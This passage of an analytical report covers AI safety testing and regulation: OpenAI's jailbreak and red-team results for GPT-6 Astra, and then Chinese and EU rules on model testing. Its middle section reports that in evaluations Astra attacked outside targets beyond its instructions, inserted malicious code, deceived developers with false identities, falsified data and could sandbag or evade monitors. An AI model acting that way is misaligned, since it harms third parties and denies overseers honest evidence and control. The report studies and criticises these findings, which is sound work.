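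- OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts, and reserves advanced hacking help for vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue.

In one test, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for code demonstrating a security flaw under the ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Most users therefore get little of this ability, but an attacker who takes over a vetted account could get much more. OpenAI includes this risk in its threat model and requires individual members of the programme to use stronger account security.

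Four outside companies tried to jailbreak the complete product. OpenAI told them which layer had blocked each attempt, information that ordinary attackers do not get. None of them found a serious jailbreak, defined as a technique that unlocks prohibited behaviour without making the model much less capable. OpenAI does not report how many independent attempts the companies made, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.

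OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks. The company added protections against them and continued testing. In one part of the search, generating Astra's answers alone took the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an older Nvidia graphics processor.

### From 59% to 91.5%

OpenAI also measured how often the model resists jailbreaks without the classifiers. On a fixed set of hacking prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused to give unsafe help 59.0% of the time and Astra 91.5%. Attacks therefore succeeded about four-fifths less often against Astra.

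The comparison probably overstates the improvement. Other AI models wrote the prompts to break OpenAI's earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was likely to do badly. Astra had not been the target, and new attacks written against it might succeed more often. Astra might also have learned to resist one attacker's style. OpenAI partly addressed this problem by taking half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in training.

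| Type of jailbreak prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

Astra scored lowest in cybersecurity, the only category in which OpenAI had judged the model Critical. This means the other layers matter most for hacking, although it doesn't prove that Astra's refusals are weakest there, because the test sets may differ in difficulty.

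The remaining 8.5% is the share of these prompts that got past the model's refusals. An attacker using the product would also have to get past the classifiers. If c is the share of these unsafe answers that the classifiers catch, the share that reaches the attacker is

8.5% × (1 − c).

If the classifiers catch 90%, for example, 0.85% of the attacks succeed. But c has to be the catch rate for answers that get past the refusals, which may be lower than the classifiers' overall rate. A prompt that makes a dangerous request look like routine security work might fool both the model and the classifier. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make such shared failures less likely.

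At 0.85% per attempt, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. But that attacker would also risk losing their account, and a single unsafe answer may be far from a complete attack. So neither 8.5% nor 0.85% is an estimate of how often real attackers succeed.

The figure also doesn't cover harmful actions that Astra takes on its own. OpenAI's main safeguard against such actions is training the model to respect limits, with monitoring as a second layer.

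### Doubts about the release

The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether Astra would go beyond its instructions. It gave the model difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs. In some of these attacks, it tried to slip malicious code into open-source software or used false identities to deceive developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

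The institute cautions that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation and might behave differently in a real system. The same problem makes good results less reassuring. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had three days with the model and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test. But in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

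OpenAI cites its own tests, including one in which the model faced extremely hard hacking problems and could have cheated by attacking the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to do so 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI added this test after the Hugging Face incident and says it did not train Astra on situations built to resemble it. Six days after the release, the company revised the system card to stress that finding no failures in such tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

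OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra reveals less about misbehaviour in its written reasoning and has more control over what it writes there. It could also underperform on a test without being caught when OpenAI told it to. A future model with this ability could appear to be below a threshold when it was not, which would undermine the kind of evidence OpenAI used for gpt-oss.

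The monitor for customers runs alongside the model, so it may detect a harmful action too late to prevent it. For some API requests, it can send an alert but cannot pause the work automatically.

OpenAI replies that most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks fewer rules than its predecessor without that instruction. A monitor that sees the model's actions as well as its reasoning also caught nearly all of the sabotage in one set of tests. OpenAI considers this enough to justify the release, but says that unless it finds new ways to show that a model behaves well, it will not let monitoring get worse "beyond a limit", which it has not specified.

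## Official rules that name the tests

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own release thresholds, and their staff decided whether a model had crossed them. Governments and regulators have also begun to tell developers what to test. The framework for US pre-release testing is unpublished, but three official texts from China and Europe are public. China's standard for generative AI services sets numerical pass marks. An opinion from the EU's privacy regulators lists attacks a developer might test but gives no pass mark. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models mainly concerns how much effort the developer must put into testing.

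### China's pass marks

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It is mainly for public AI services that can influence public opinion, and it supports the government's system for registering them. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies helped to draft it. A catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* classes it as recommended rather than mandatory.

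The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or promoting violence or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as revealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of people's rights, including their privacy. The last two, inaccurate and useless answers, apply to services such as medical advice. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31.

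The provider writes three banks of test questions and draws a random sample from each:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

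For the largest bank, the provider has people check one sample and software check another, and the model must reach 90% on both. The 90% mark is in the main text, but the other numbers come from an appendix marked "for reference", which also includes an instruction for providers to update the banks at least once a month.

The 90% applies to the model's output before any filtering. A provider therefore can't reach 90% by adding a keyword filter, and the finished service may be safer than the score suggests.

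The limit on unnecessary refusals is a good feature because a model that refused everything would do well on the first two banks but fail the third. FAR.AI's leaderboard had no such check. But the questions that a model should answer mostly cover China's political system, culture and history, along with topics such as gender and health, so a model could pass and still refuse many harmless questions about chemistry or computer security.

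### What a fixed question bank misses

A score of 90% on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about two percentage points, which is precise enough to identify a model that often gives unacceptable answers to plain questions. Repeating the test after an update would also show whether the model had become much worse.

A model can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass, so passing does not rule out rare failures. Those failures may also all be on the same few subjects. The bank needs only 50 questions on each kind of discrimination or forbidden political content, and only 20 on each of the other risks. A model that failed every question in three of the 50-question categories would lose 7.5 percentage points and still pass. If the bank had the minimum of 20 questions on invasion of privacy, failing all of them would lower the score by one percentage point.

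The minimums for all 31 risks add up to 1,130 questions. The provider can therefore choose the subjects of the other 870, and could choose ones its model handles well.

Testing with a fixed bank also leaves out attackers who read a refusal and try again. Monthly updates add newly discovered jailbreaks only if the provider includes them. The standard also includes an instruction for providers to monitor user input for malicious attacks. The corresponding check covers whether the provider has a monitoring system and keeps logs, and sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed.

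The 31 risks do not explicitly include help with biological weapons or hacking, although some of that help would count as content that the law prohibits. The tests also do not measure what the model could do if it did not refuse. A very capable model and a weak one could therefore get the same score, even though a jailbreak of the capable one would do far more harm.

For privacy, the standard relies mainly on checks of the training data. An assessor draws at least 4,000 items at random, and any that contain personal information must have the person's consent or another legal justification. If all items in a sample of 4,000 pass, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the share of violations at about 0.075%. In a collection of a billion documents, up to 750,000 could still contain personal information that the provider had no right to use. The output tests include questions about privacy, but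 they don't test for membership inference or measure how often training data can be extracted.

CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### Europe's test for anonymous models

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) responds to Ireland's regulator, which had asked whether a model trained on personal data still contains any.

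Whether a model is anonymous matters because the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous information. If a model is anonymous, a company can run it without treating the model itself as a store of personal data, and unlawful collection of the training data should not affect how the model is used later. Developers therefore have a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous.

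The EDPB rejects the idea that every trained model is anonymous. It excludes models built to reveal personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice. For other models, two things must be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning any person whose data the developer used:

- the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model
- the likelihood that someone could obtain it by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

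In webinar slides, the EDPB (2025) rephrased "insignificant" as "very unlikely". Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. They may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can access.

Because this test covers "any data subject", a low average memorisation rate, like the one Google reported for Gemma 2, would not be enough to meet it.

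The EDPB's examples of attacks a developer could test include membership inference, model inversion, reconstruction, regurgitation of training data, and attribute inference, in which an attacker deduces an unknown fact about a person. The EDPB warns regulators that resisting well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks".

The opinion does not specify how strong the attacks should be. A developer could run only Min-K%, which did little better than guessing in the OLMo 2 experiment, and truthfully say it tested membership inference and found almost nothing. The EDPB's footnotes cite Carlini and colleagues' paper on LiRA and Zhang and colleagues' paper on why outsiders cannot prove membership, but regulators do not have to ask for either paper's methods.

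The opinion also sets no acceptable error rate. VaultGemma's guarantee limits an attacker to a true positive rate of about 7.4% at a 1% false positive rate, for a text that fills one training sequence. A regulator could call that insignificant because most attacks on a given person would fail, or significant because a flag multiplies the odds of membership by up to about seven. The opinion supports differential privacy as a method but doesn't specify a value of ε.

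This vagueness has a practical justification, since the EDPB describes research on extraction as "particularly dynamic" and a fixed test could soon become too weak. A rule that counted only exact matches, for instance, would have missed most of what Gemma 3 memorised. But the EDPB leaves national regulators to judge each model case by case, so the practical meaning of "insignificant" will depend on their decisions, and two regulators could disagree about the same results.

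Developers carry the burden of proof. Their records should ideally show who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, and what the results were. If a regulator cannot confirm that the protections worked, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. Developers are better placed than outsiders to provide this evidence because they control the training data.

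A developer whose anonymity claim fails may still be able to release the model. The developer can accept that the model contains personal data and try to justify its use on a legal ground, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the people concerned.

### The EU code's rules on effort

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary. Developers may show compliance in other ways, and following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

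The code's chapter on safety and security covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The chapter's chairs assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the code's signatories, and xAI signed the safety chapter, according to Commission text quoted by AI for Less Suffering.

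Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. The list does not include leaks of training data.

The rules on elicitation are stricter than anything in the Chinese standard. Developers must use methods that are at least state of the art to avoid underestimating the model's capabilities, and guard against sandbagging. Samwald and colleagues suggest adjusting the computing time and tools, improving the prompts, and fine-tuning the model. At a minimum, the testers must match the skill of the attackers in the developer's risk scenarios. They must also test the model with tools like those its users will have.

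Testers should get a helpful-only version of the model if one exists. They should also get enough engineering support to find software faults and refusals that lower the scores, such as GPT-5.4's refusals in ExploitGym.

Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Outside testers have sometimes had much less time; Apollo Research, for example, had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

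Developers must also attack their own safeguards, for example with jailbreaks and fine-tuning. The more a release depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly they must test it, so the safeguards on a model like Astra would need far more testing than those on a model that could do little harm without them. But the code specifies no number of attempts and no maximum attack success rate.

### Outside evaluators and their limits

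Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. One applies when a developer searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint any. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. The new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of no other reason to expect more risk. To limit the danger that many small improvements add up, the code requires that the reference model has had a full assessment or was on the market before the code appeared. Models that were already on the market may never have had such an assessment.

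After release, developers must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. Evaluators who test a model before release should control the publication of their results, within confidentiality limits. METR did not have this control when it reviewed the gpt-oss tests.

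It is less clear how much access evaluators get before the release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. The code calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not define what that means in practice.

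Each developer sets its own pass mark by dividing each of the four risks into measurable levels based on what the model can do, deciding which levels are acceptable with which safeguards, and adding a safety margin. The margin must allow for poor elicitation and for safeguards that attackers get around. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before releasing the model.

Before the release, the developer has to justify all this in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report includes all the relevant test results, the elicitation methods and at least five random samples of the model's work from each test. The developer must also give the office an unredacted copy of its safety framework. A signatory therefore could not withhold its risk levels from the office the way OpenAI withheld its biology thresholds from METR,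 though the public may still not see those levels.

### Enforcement by late 2026

The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. It announced the start of enforcement in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

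The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

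In September, a spokesman for the Commission said it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Such a recall would be based on a law written for AI, whereas the US government used export controls against Fable 5.

By October, the AI Office had also questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’*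 (2026).

Requests for information are the mildest of these powers, and using the stronger ones will take staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before enforcement began. Anthropic's system card for a single release is more than 200 pages long. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism within Europe of the pace of enforcement and its resources.

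### Passing without a safer model

The texts leave different choices to the developer:

| Text | Test | Effort | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Subjects and minimum number of questions fixed, questions written by the provider | Minimum samples, no adaptive attacks | 90% acceptable answers, at least 95% correct refusals, at most 5% wrong ones |
| EDPB opinion | Examples of attacks, none compulsory | Means that someone is reasonably likely to use | "Insignificant" likelihood, no number |
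| EU code | Four risks fixed, methods chosen by the developer | At least state of the art and equal to the relevant attackers | Set and justified by the developer |

A Chinese provider writes both the test questions and the criteria for judging the answers, so it could pass by making the questions easy or the criteria lenient. The standard also suggests training a model on a bank of risky questions and then retesting it, but does not require different questions for the final test. Such training may make the model safer on those questions, but the score would then overstate how safe it is on others. An outside body could prevent much of this by keeping its own secret bank of questions and using the same pass marks.

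A developer that wants to call its model anonymous could choose attacks it expects to fail. It could test for extraction only after training the model to refuse, or count only exact matches and report the average. The EDPB gives regulators grounds to reject such evidence, since they must also consider direct access to the model and the risk to each individual. But regulators need enough technical knowledge to notice what the developer left out.

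Under the EU code, a developer could write its risk scenarios around unskilled attackers, which would lower the standard of elicitation it has to meet. It could also set its risk levels so high that the model stays below them. It would have to defend both choices in its report, but the strength of that check depends largely on how closely the AI Office reads the report.

The five random samples from each test may not reveal careless work. Suppose the model gave up in 10% of the runs because of a software fault that the testers could easily have fixed. Five samples would include at least one such run only 41% of the time. With 30 samples, the chance would be about 96%. The AI Office can ask for the extra samples, but its staff then have to read them.
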